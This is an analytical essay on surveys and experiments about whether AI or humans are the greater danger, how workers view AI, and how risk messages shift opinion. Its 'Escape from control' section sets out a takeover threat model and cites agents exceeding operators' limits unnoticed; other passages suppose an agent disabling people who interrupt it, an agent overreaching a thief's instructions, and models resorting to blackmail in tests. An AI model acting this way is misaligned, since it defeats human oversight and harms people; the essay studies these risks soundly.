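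People resist AI much more when the decision is about what a person deserves. Rutgers found in 2026 that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision unsupervised on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement at all. One reason may be that people can disagree about who deserves parole even when they agree on all the facts, while a scan either shows a tumour or doesn't. Quinnipiac also told its respondents to assume AI was more accurate, which probably made them more willing to accept it.

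These results don't show whether people think AI discriminates more than humans do. A loan applicant might expect a bank manager to be more prejudiced than a computer but still want a manager to make the final decision, because the applicant can argue with a manager. Another might reject the computer because it learned from past decisions by prejudiced managers. Both would be among those who don't want AI to decide alone.

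People are also less comfortable with AI when its mistakes would be more serious. In a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that people were comfortable using AI for proofreading or searching, but less so for diagnoses, taxes, personal finances or driving a taxi. Those who didn't want AI to handle their money or drive their taxi were also more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it for analysis. This suggests that some people are generally reluctant to hand decisions to AI.

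People may trust AI more than they trust the leaders of the companies that make it. In a Rutgers survey in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans said they were confident in AI to act in the public interest. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 24% of respondents had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The comparison is weak, however, because the surveys were nearly two years apart and the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% over roughly that period.

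A person could give any of these answers while holding any view about whether AI or humans are the greater threat to humanity. Someone might refuse to let AI decide on parole because it makes silly mistakes, and for the same reason think it couldn't threaten anyone's survival.

### Weapons and human choices

The simplest argument that humans are the greater danger is that they already have the means of mass destruction. Governments have nuclear weapons, and one government has used two in war. We also know from history what can lead people to start wars. In the YouGov survey, most Americans picked nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction, and 34% picked climate change, which also results from human decisions.

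This argument is strong for the present but weaker for the future, because it compares weapons that exist with AI systems that may not exist yet. People could start a nuclear war today, but we can infer little from that about which danger will be greater in 2040.

AI could also make people more dangerous. A questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), a survey group at the University of Maryland, describes concerns that bad actors could use powerful AI to take down energy grids or seize control of military weapons. If these concerns are justified, we can't estimate the future danger from humans without considering how capable AI will become.

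Another argument is that humans are the greater danger because every harm from AI begins with a human choice. People decide to build a system, what to train it on, and when to release it. This is true, but by this reasoning AI could never be the greater danger, even if it killed everyone against the wishes of the people who built it.

If a careless technician lets a virus escape from a laboratory, the technician is to blame for the outbreak, but anyone who wants to contain it still has to understand the virus. Similarly, humans can be responsible for an AI disaster even if the AI is what people would have to bring under control.

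The argument from human choices is more useful for deciding who should act, because laws can punish companies and their managers but not a computer program. So even someone who fears only autonomous AI has reason to focus on the people who make and release it.

Fortune (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". On this view, people wrongly attribute their own wish to dominate others to machines, which could be far cleverer than people without having it. He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought that this was many years away and that experts could be trusted to keep AI safe.

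A system can do great harm without wanting to rule anyone, though LeCun may be right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. An agent told to finish a task might disable whatever gets in its way, including people who try to interrupt it. LeCun's argument also depends on experts being careful, and the public has little trust in the companies that employ many of them.

### Escape from control

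The main argument that AI is the greater danger is that a system more capable than people could escape their control. In this argument, AI first becomes better than people at skills that bring power, such as hacking, planning and persuasion. It then pursues a goal its makers didn't intend, and people either don't notice in time or can't stop it.

A catastrophe requires all three. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI becomes that capable, a 50% chance that such a system would pursue unintended goals, and a 25% chance that people would then fail to stop it. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but separating the steps helps show where people disagree. LeCun granted that AI would eventually become more capable than people, so the dispute was about what such systems would do and whether experts could keep them safe.

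The steps also affect each other. The same hacking skill that makes a system powerful could help it avoid detection, so the chance of stopping it probably falls as its abilities grow.

The Straits Times reports that neither company knew at first what the agents had done in OpenAI's accident. This supports part of this argument, because it shows that AI systems can already exceed the limits their operators set without anyone noticing immediately. It is much weaker evidence that people would be unable to regain control, because the companies did eventually find out.

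A record is informative only if it is long enough, which weakens the argument that humans are the greater danger because they have a long record of war and AI has no record of comparable destruction. For example, there has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. If the chance of one had been 3.6% every year, the probability of avoiding one for all 81 years would have been 0.964⁸¹, or about 5%. The record is therefore good evidence that the average annual risk was lower than 3.6%, but not that it was negligible, because even at 1% a year there would have been a 44% chance of 81 years without a nuclear war.

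If AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe had existed for two years without causing one, the same standard would rule out only an annual risk above about 78%. If such systems don't exist yet, there is no such record.

The risk of extinction is also hard to judge from the past, because nobody would be alive to record a war that killed everyone. People will always find that humanity has survived so far, however lucky it was. The long peace between nuclear powers may therefore make human beings look less dangerous than they are.

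The lack of a track record makes the size of the danger from AI uncertain, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. People therefore have to rely on comparisons. Those who see AI as one more invention can point to earlier machines that frightened people and turned out to be manageable, but anyone who thinks that AI can replace human judgement will find those machines a poor guide. In the 2025 Gallup survey that found Americans evenly split over whether AI is a new kind of threat, 59% thought that it would reduce the need for humans to do important or creative tasks, an effect that most people wouldn't expect of an ordinary tool.

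### AI as a protector

If humans are a grave danger to themselves, AI might make the world safer. It could help spot a new epidemic early, check whether countries are keeping to an arms treaty, or warn a president that a missile alert is probably false.

AI makes the world safer overall only if it reduces the danger from humans by more than the danger it adds. Suppose that without AI, people have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and that AI reduces this to 7% but adds a separate 4% risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (0.93 × 0.96), or about 10.7%. Humans are still the greater danger, at 7% against 4%, yet AI has made the world slightly less safe. If AI had instead cut the human risk to 5%, the total would be 8.8%, and AI would have made the world safer.

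Whether AI is worth building depends on how much it changes the total danger, which none of these polls measure. Knowing whether AI or humans are the greater danger isn't enough to decide.

An AI protector also has to answer to someone. If it obeys a government, that government can use it against its enemies or its own citizens. If it can overrule governments to stop a war, it is outside their control, and everyone has to hope that its judgement is good. Narrower systems avoid much of this problem. Software that checks missile alerts can prevent a mistake without the power to launch or block anything, but it can't stop leaders who are determined to fight.

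The public seems to see more promise in AI for science than for security. In the Gallup poll that Semafor describes, six in ten Americans thought AI would improve scientific research, but only 37% thought it would help national security. Very few people support letting AI make unsupervised decisions about loans and parole, which suggests that few would accept an AI protector with power over governments.

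### Choosing humans without thinking AI safe

Someone who says that humans are the greater danger may still be afraid of AI, because the lesser of two dangers can still be serious. The polls show that many people hold both views.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 52% were more concerned about human misuse. These add up to 125%, so at least 25% of adults must have given both answers. That is at least 48% of the people who chose human misuse, and the true share is probably higher because this is the smallest overlap the two results allow.

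The 2016 poll has a similar overlap. Two in three adults called human intelligence the greater threat, and 68% thought it was a good idea for every device with AI to have an "off button", so at least a third must have held both views. Another 15% thought an off button would be pointless because the devices would just turn themselves back on.

People can also call AI the greater threat without opposing it. In 2016, 30% said that AI was a greater threat than human intelligence, but when asked whether the effort to advance AI was important, unnecessary or dangerous, only 15% chose "dangerous". At least half of the people who saw AI as the greater threat therefore chose some other description.

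Newer polls also suggest that people who fear human misuse of AI still want AI to be controlled. In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, roughly eight in ten people rated human control of AI highly important, but only 33% said autonomous agents were their greater concern. Some may have wanted control over AI because they distrust the people who would use it.

The two dangers also overlap in practice. Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to steal from one bank. The agent finds a weakness that many banks share, exploits it everywhere, and brings down the country's payment system, which the thief never wanted. The attack would not have happened without the thief, but it would have hit only one bank if the agent had not decided to go further. If a poll made people choose between calling this misuse and calling it autonomous harm, either answer would be reasonable.

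For the same reason, the shares of danger from humans and AI don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose that, out of 100 possible AI disasters, 70 could happen only if a person intended harm and 50 only if an AI system went beyond its instructions. At least 20 would need both. Misuse would be involved in more of the disasters, but reliable AI would still prevent half of them.

Even surveys of specialists can combine human and AI causes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, included one question about extinction caused by future AI advances and another about extinction caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. The second wording makes human failure part of the cause, although the AI systems would do the damage, so a respondent could describe the same event as a failure by people or as a danger from AI.

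The safeguards against people misusing AI and against AI itself only partly overlap. Training an AI system to refuse criminal requests would make it harder for a thief to get its help, but it might do little about a system that ignores its instructions. A reliable way to shut the system down would help in both cases, provided that the person in charge wanted to prevent the harm.

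## What working people think

Workers can judge separately whether AI is useful in their work and whether it endangers their own jobs, jobs in general, or humanity. An accountant might use AI every day and expect it to put thousands of accountants out of work, but feel safe herself because her clients trust her, and never have thought about extinction. Surveys of workers nearly always cover jobs and usefulness, but hardly ever the danger to humanity.

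### Who counts as a worker

Some surveys of workers begin with a sample of all adults, which includes pensioners, students and full-time parents. The Heldrich Center's *U.S. Workers Assess the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (2024) describes a survey of 1,038 American adults from a probability panel in November 2023. Only 737 of them were working or looking for work, and 677 had a job. The margin of error is ±3.6 points for all adults, ±4.3 for the labour force and ±4.5 for people with jobs.

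Leaving out retired people changes some results more than others. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that between 72% and 74% of adults in each age group under 65 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 63% of those aged 65 and over. Weighted by the mix of ages in the Heldrich sample, those figures give about 71% for all adults and 73% for those under 65, so leaving out older people barely changes the result. It makes much more difference when the question is about someone's own job, since most older people don't have one.

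Education matters too, because people in work are more likely to have a degree than people who aren't. In the Heldrich survey, 36% of employed people without a four-year degree were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or occupation, compared with 20% of those with one.

Academic researchers often recruit people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling pictures. They do all of that work on a computer, whereas only half of employed Americans say a lot of their work involves computers and 17% say none of it does, according to YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026). A sample of online task workers therefore has few roofers or care assistants, and probably too many people whose paid tasks AI can already do.

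The staff of one firm are no better a substitute, because they share an industry, an employer and a policy on AI. In August 2026, Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance and between 8% and 17% in seven other industries. Staff may also be reluctant to tell their employer that they dislike a tool it has just paid for.

### My job and everyone else's

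In the Heldrich survey, 71% of the labour force were concerned about AI's impact on jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about AI eliminating their own job. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found a wider gap in December 2025. Ten per cent of workers worried about losing their job to AI, while 60% expected layoffs because of AI or fewer workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%.

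Workers can be right both to expect layoffs in their industry and to feel safe in their own jobs. If AI eliminates one job in 20 in an industry, everyone who predicted layoffs there is correct, and so are most of the people who felt safe. The Boston Fed also counted people as worried about their own job only if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, a stricter test than expecting some layoffs in the industry.

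Women in the Heldrich survey were much more concerned than men about AI's impact on jobs in general (78% compared with 64%), but almost equally concerned about their own jobs (30% and 29%). Concern about one's own job varied far more by income and race. It was 45% among workers with household incomes below $50,000 and 18% among those with $100,000 or more, and 43% among workers of colour compared with 20% among white workers. The margins of error for these groups are between about 5 and 8 points, so the large gaps are real but their exact size is uncertain.

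Workers' fear for their own jobs seems to have grown. In the Boston Fed's surveys, the share with this fear roughly doubled from 5% in December 2024. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. That is a record for Gallup's question, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026).

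The level of workers' concern about losing their jobs to AI is harder to determine than the trend. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, in which 18% thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked for a probability instead, and the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

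| Survey | Date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heldrich Center | November 2023 | Concern that AI will eliminate one's job or occupation | 30% |
| Boston Fed | December 2025 | Worry about losing one's job to AI, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | 10% |
| Gallup | February 2026 | AI or automation likely to eliminate one's job within five years | 18% |
| Hartley and colleagues | Up to March 2026 | Average probability of losing one's job to generative AI within two years | 20% |
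| Saad | Published September 2026 | Worry that technology could make one's job obsolete | 27% |

Differences between the surveys explain why fear appears to fall by two-thirds between 2023 and 2025 and then nearly triple. The Heldrich figure includes people who were only "somewhat concerned", and Saad's covers all technology, including robots and self-checkout tills. The samples also differ. The Boston Fed surveyed about 1,300 heads of household, which leaves out young workers who live with their parents. Gallup's February survey covered employees of organisations, so it left out job seekers and probably most of the self-employed.

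The 20% from Hartley and colleagues is an average estimate, not the share of workers who expect to lose their job. Among workers who didn't use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled the average up.

That average also looks too high compared with people's other expectations. In a 2024 New York Fed survey cited by Hartley and colleagues, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason in the next 12 months at 13% on average. If the risk stays the same in the second year, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.87², or about 24%. AI alone would then account for most of the risk. Some workers may believe this, but people also tend to overestimate a risk when a question singles it out. The AI survey's sample came from Dynata's volunteer panel, which could also have raised the average.

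Hartley and colleagues conclude that these fears have not come true, because they found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is good evidence that AI had not yet caused mass layoffs, but weaker evidence about whether the workers are wrong, since they were predicting the next two years.

Pessimism about jobs in general has probably grown too. In November 2023, 67% of the labour force told the Heldrich Center that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ daha çok işi yok edecek mi?* reports that 83% of American adults expected this in an Elon University survey in August 2026. The firm SSRS ran both surveys. Elon's included retired people, who tend to be less pessimistic about jobs, which should have lowered its figure. Differences in wording could still explain part of the rise.

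Workers have also become more pessimistic about AI in general. In Pew Research Center's October 2024 survey of 5,273 employed adults, 52% were worried about how employers would use AI in future, 36% were hopeful, and 32% expected fewer job opportunities for themselves in the long run (*U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, 2025). JFF, an American non-profit that works on training and employment, found in 2024 that more workers thought AI did good than harm across society. In its next survey, 44% thought it did harm and 38% thought it did good, according to CIO Dive, and the share who were optimistic about AI's impact on workers had fallen by 10 points to 39%.

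### Usefulness at work

In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup. UA.News' *Employee engagement in the US falls to lowest level since 2011* reports that Gallup's workforce survey that month covered 21,648 people, with a margin of error of ±1 point.

A July 2026 Rutgers survey of volunteers found that a smaller share of employed adults, 44%, used AI for work, up from 32% in late 2024. Gallup counts people who asked a chatbot for help just twice last year, and some of them may not think of themselves as using AI for work. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

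Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of employees whose employers had adopted AI thought it had improved their productivity, including 17% who called the effect extremely positive. About half of employees work for such an employer, so those who saw an improvement make up roughly a third of all employees. The changes also seem modest, as just 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how their organisation works. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

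The Boston Fed's results look much less favourable. Among workers with some exposure to AI, only 6% strongly agreed that they felt more productive since its introduction, and 47% strongly disagreed. Many in that 47% had not handed any tasks to AI, so they had little reason to feel more productive. Gallup asked only people whose employers had adopted AI, and "somewhat positive" is an easier answer to give than "strongly agree".

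A survey of executives would make AI look more useful than it is to most employees. In organisations that provide AI tools, 67% of leaders use them at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees who manage nobody, according to Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026). The tools suit desk work, and leaders do a lot of it. Managers who use AI are also more likely than other users to say it has helped their productivity, Fortune (2026) reports.

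Use at work also varies by country. Hartley and colleagues ran comparable surveys abroad and found that fewer than 25% of workers in Italy, Canada and Japan used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with about 40% or more in the United States, Ireland, Britain and Australia. These rates don't closely match how worried people in each country are about AI. Canada, Ireland and Britain were all near the top for worry in Gallup's study with Microsoft, although Canadians used AI at work much less than the Irish or the British. That study covered all adults, so Canadian workers may feel differently from Canadians as a whole.

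### Danger to humanity

The clearest survey of workers on extinction covers only one occupation. In 2022, Spiceworks Ziff Davis, which runs a network for information technology staff, polled 1,400 technology professionals in North America, Europe, Asia and Latin America. Nextgov's *49% of Tech Pros Believe AI Poses ‘Existential Threat’ to Humanity* reports that 49% said innovations in AI "could lead to human extinction", which is weaker wording than the headline's.

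Even people who think the risk is tiny could agree with that wording. About as many respondents (51%) said that AI would put IT jobs at risk. If the 49% who agreed had meant that extinction was likely, we would expect many more people to worry about those jobs, because extinction would end them too. Two-thirds (67%) expected AI to be critical to business strategy, so at least 16% must have seen it as both critical to business and a possible cause of extinction.

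The technology professionals in this survey are mostly people who run computer systems for their employers, so they belong to the general workforce rather than to the experts who build AI. Familiarity with computers evidently didn't convince them that AI was safe. But we can't tell whether they were more or less afraid than other workers, because nobody asked a comparison group the same question. The survey also predates ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, and many of these people now use AI every day.

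National polls about extinction rarely publish separate results for workers. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival. Even if everyone outside the workforce was concerned, at least 55% of workers must have been too, before allowing for sampling error. The true share of workers is probably close to 73%, since retired people are unlikely to be unanimous.

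### Whether using AI calms people

In 2023, the workers whose jobs were most exposed to AI seemed unworried about it. The Star's *Workers most exposed to AI have little fear, survey shows* describes a Pew survey that defined exposure as the likelihood that AI will replace or help with a job's activities. About half the workers in professional, scientific and technical services were highly exposed, but only 14% of workers in that sector expected AI to hurt them more than it helped. Workers in less exposed industries, such as retail and transport, were more pessimistic.

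By 2026, workers more exposed to AI were more afraid for their jobs. Hartley and colleagues found that workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed ones. Similarly, 23% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup in February 2026 that they were likely to lose their job to AI or automation. The figure for all employees was 18%, which implies about 15% among everyone else.

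Workers who use AI more are also more afraid of losing their jobs to technology. Makridis analyses four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026 in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*. In most waves, employees who used AI at least a few times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to say that technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Usually only 3% to 4% of all workers gave that answer, so it was uncommon even among frequent users.

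Makridis's pattern goes back to 2023, so a change in opinion doesn't fully explain the contrast with Pew. Pew asked whether AI would help or hurt people at work over 20 years, while Gallup asked about losing a job within five. A programmer could expect AI to raise her pay and productivity and still see a one-in-four chance that her employer will decide it needs fewer programmers. But opinion has also changed somewhat. Makridis found that the gap in fear between more and less exposed occupations began to widen in early 2026.

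AI use has a different relationship with each kind of worry:

- People who use AI at work put the chance of losing their job to it at 25%, compared with 18% for those who don't, according to Hartley and colleagues. The question went to non-users only in the final wave, so the two figures may not cover quite the same period.
- On jobs in general, use makes almost no difference. In the Elon University survey, 80% of adults who had used a chatbot in the past week expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, compared with 83% of all adults.
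- On AI as a whole, Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all adults.
- On society, users are clearly more positive, as both Annenberg and Gallup found.

Familiarity with AI may make people less worried about its threat to society but more worried about their own jobs. Someone who spends all day correcting a chatbot's mistakes may doubt that it could take over the world but still see how it could do half of their work.

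None of this shows that using AI causes the fear, because AI users may differ from other workers in other ways. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already. Hartley and colleagues found that about 20% of workers earning under $50,000 used generative AI at work, rising to nearly 50% of those earning over $200,000. But income alone doesn't explain the fear, since well-paid workers were the least afraid for their jobs in the Heldrich survey, yet AI users are no less afraid than other workers. Income differences may even hide part of the link between use and fear.

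A more serious alternative is that people use AI most in the jobs it can do best. Those workers would then have reason to worry even if they had never used AI. Hartley and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing people of similar backgrounds within the same broad occupational group. People who used AI ten hours more a week put their chance of losing their job 3.2 points higher on average. But the groups are very broad. "Legal occupations" includes both judges and paralegals, and paralegals may well have more use for AI and also be more likely to lose their jobs to it.

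Fear could also lead workers to use AI. A worker who hears that layoffs are coming might start using it every day to look indispensable. Makridis followed the same people over time, which removes the effect of stable traits such as a gloomy temperament but can't show whether the fear or the AI use came first.

Workers' fear of AI seems to depend on how they use it as well as how much. Hartley and colleagues found that workers with above-average fear were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Nearly half of the less fearful users had it help with writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who watch AI do the core of their job learn that it could replace them, while those who use it for drafts see it as an assistant.

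The Boston Fed found that fear of job loss was highest among workers who were neutral about whether AI had made them more productive. After adjustment for income, industry, age and other traits, their estimated chance of worrying about losing their job was 21.2%, compared with 6.4% for workers who strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive and 6.1% for those who strongly agreed. The Boston Fed's researchers think that the neutral group had handed some tasks to AI without gaining much, and felt they were falling behind.

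This is plausible, but the evidence at both ends of the scale is weak. Fewer than 80 people strongly agreed, since they were 6% of a sample that can't have exceeded about 1,300. Some of those who strongly disagreed may have ticked that answer for every statement, which would make them seem neither helped by AI nor afraid of it.

Good management may reduce workers' fear of losing their jobs. Makridis found that the link between frequent AI use and this fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who felt most respected, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Gallup sells advice on management, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Respected workers may also have better reasons to feel safe, since a manager who plans to keep someone is likely to treat them well.

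Many workers don't get to choose whether they use AI, which is another weakness in the theory that calm people choose it and anxious people avoid it. In the Rutgers survey, 44% used AI for work and 31% had jobs that required it. If all those required to use AI did so, they made up about 70% of users at work. An employer could test directly whether using AI changes workers' fears by giving it to randomly chosen teams a few months before the rest, and asking everyone about their fears before and after.

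## What changes people's answers

If researchers randomly choose who reads a warning about AI, the two groups differ beforehand only by chance, so a clear difference in their answers afterwards must come from the warning. Researchers can't identify the cause of a change between two polls in this way, because news, prices, politics and AI itself also change in the meantime.

In experiments so far, warnings of catastrophe have modestly shifted people's views of AI, and changing the words used to describe AI has hardly shifted them.

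### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 volunteers from the online panel Prolific. They ran one experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans.

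Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, or saw no headlines at all. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the sets would differ in content and not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or the size of their impact. Hoes and Gilardi give effect sizes for the catastrophe headlines, since the dispute is about those:

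| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28* |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25* |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18* |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 |
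| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would seem to be confirmed by chance even if all were wrong.

The headlines raised AI's rated capability for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in four moving up a step. They mostly didn't reduce concern about present harms, since six of the seven effects were increases. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it, and the simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16, which could easily be chance. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger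 than its evidence supports, but any distraction from present harms was small.

The drop also came from the least convincing question, which asked how great the impact of existential risks would be if they occurred. Participants rated it about as high as the impact of present harms. Nothing could have a greater impact than extinction, so some people probably gave it a low rating because they didn't expect it to happen.

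In the paper's press release, the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are much more worried about present risks. But he and Hoes compared ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, which don't measure worry directly.

The experiments also can't show whether talk of extinction distracts governments from AI's present harms, because survey respondents can rate both dangers high, while a minister with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point and lists funding and regulators' attention among the open questions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the wider evidence and finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction.

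### Which warnings people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages for each of six themes. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four random messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

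Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people preferred, but didn't check whether anyone changed their opinion or signed a petition, so the results don't show that warnings about extinction fail to change minds. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can greatly lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which gives them a reason to want the right answer but also a reason to defend their organisations' strategies.

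They attribute the result partly to people's reluctance to think about death, which they expect will lead most people to dismiss a message about extinction. In the Zurich experiments, people who read about catastrophe rated it as a greater danger, which is evidence against a strong version of this explanation. But a message can raise someone's estimate of a risk and still not be the most likely to get them to write to their representative.

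### Human-like language

Writers often describe AI systems as thinking, deciding or wanting. Critics say such language misleads people about what the systems are and adds to fear and hype. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans through Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

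Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four of the five reading packets were neutral explanations of either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). Each topic had one version that described the technology in human-like terms and one that used plain terms. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet warned of AI's dangers, using a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's research on AI systems that resorted to blackmail in tests.

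The average changes on three of the topics, each measured on a five-point scale, were:

| Packet | AI is good for society | Safety testing works | Humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
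| Dangers of AI | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The human-like and plain versions had nearly the same effect. Hou and colleagues compared them using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. On AI's effect on society, the hypothesis that the wording made no difference predicted the data about eight times as well as the hypothesis that it made a difference of the size they considered meaningful. The evidence favored no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

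One sitting may be too short a test, because most participants had presumably read for years about AI that thinks and decides, and a few plain pages could hardly undo that.

The packet on dangers changed opinions, probably more than Hou and colleagues report. They found no clear change in its readers' fear of losing control because they compared each reader's answers before and after, even though the two sets of questions on this topic were different. The first set included, for instance, whether people might rely too much on AI, and the second whether people might become unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the claims in the second set were stronger. It fell least among people who had read about the dangers, so the packet seems to have made them more afraid of losing control than they would otherwise have been.

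This experiment and the Zurich ones measured opinions in the same session as the reading. News framing can have effects that last beyond the first exposure, according to a review cited in *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, but nobody has shown how long the effects in these experiments last.

### From fear to policy

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes an older experiment that tested whether warnings change what people want governments to do. In a June 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe told 2,000 American adults that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. One urged heavy investment to stay ahead, while the other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. Of those two, one quoted Elon Musk and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using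 AI for the good of all people and not to destroy civilisation.

The Center for the Governance of AI found that neither the nationalist message nor the one quoting Hawking on the threat to humanity changed support for military investment in AI or for cooperation with China. Only the article quoting Musk had an effect, and it slightly lowered support for military investment. The Hawking and Musk warnings described the same danger, so the difference in their effects may be due to chance or to the person quoted.

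Zhang and Dafoe asked about only two policies towards China, and someone newly afraid of AI could sensibly want more military spending, more cooperation or both. They didn't test whether the message increased support for regulating or pausing AI.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

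Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the middle ones were 20 points wide, so the median could only move in large jumps. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

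Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Two people are too few to show that experts found the arguments weak.

The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, so we can't infer anything about the public from its 50% starting point. Random switching between answers probably doesn't explain the shift, since 29 people moved up and only six moved down. But without a control group, we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about extinction, or of wanting to give the answer that seemed expected. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the results overstate the change. Soares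 was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, leaders and staff of AI companies publicly warned about the technology, yet the share of Quinnipiac respondents who answered "more harm than good" was about the same that month as in March. This is weak evidence that the warnings had no effect. If both polls had margins of about 3.5 points, the true share could have risen by as much as 3 points. It could also have fallen over the summer and then risen again. And the warnings were largely about losing control of AI, which someone could take seriously without expecting more harm from the chatbot they use at work.

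OpenAI's decision to withhold a model can't have affected Quinnipiac's September result much, if at all, because Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, the day after interviewing ended.

### What moved between spring and summer

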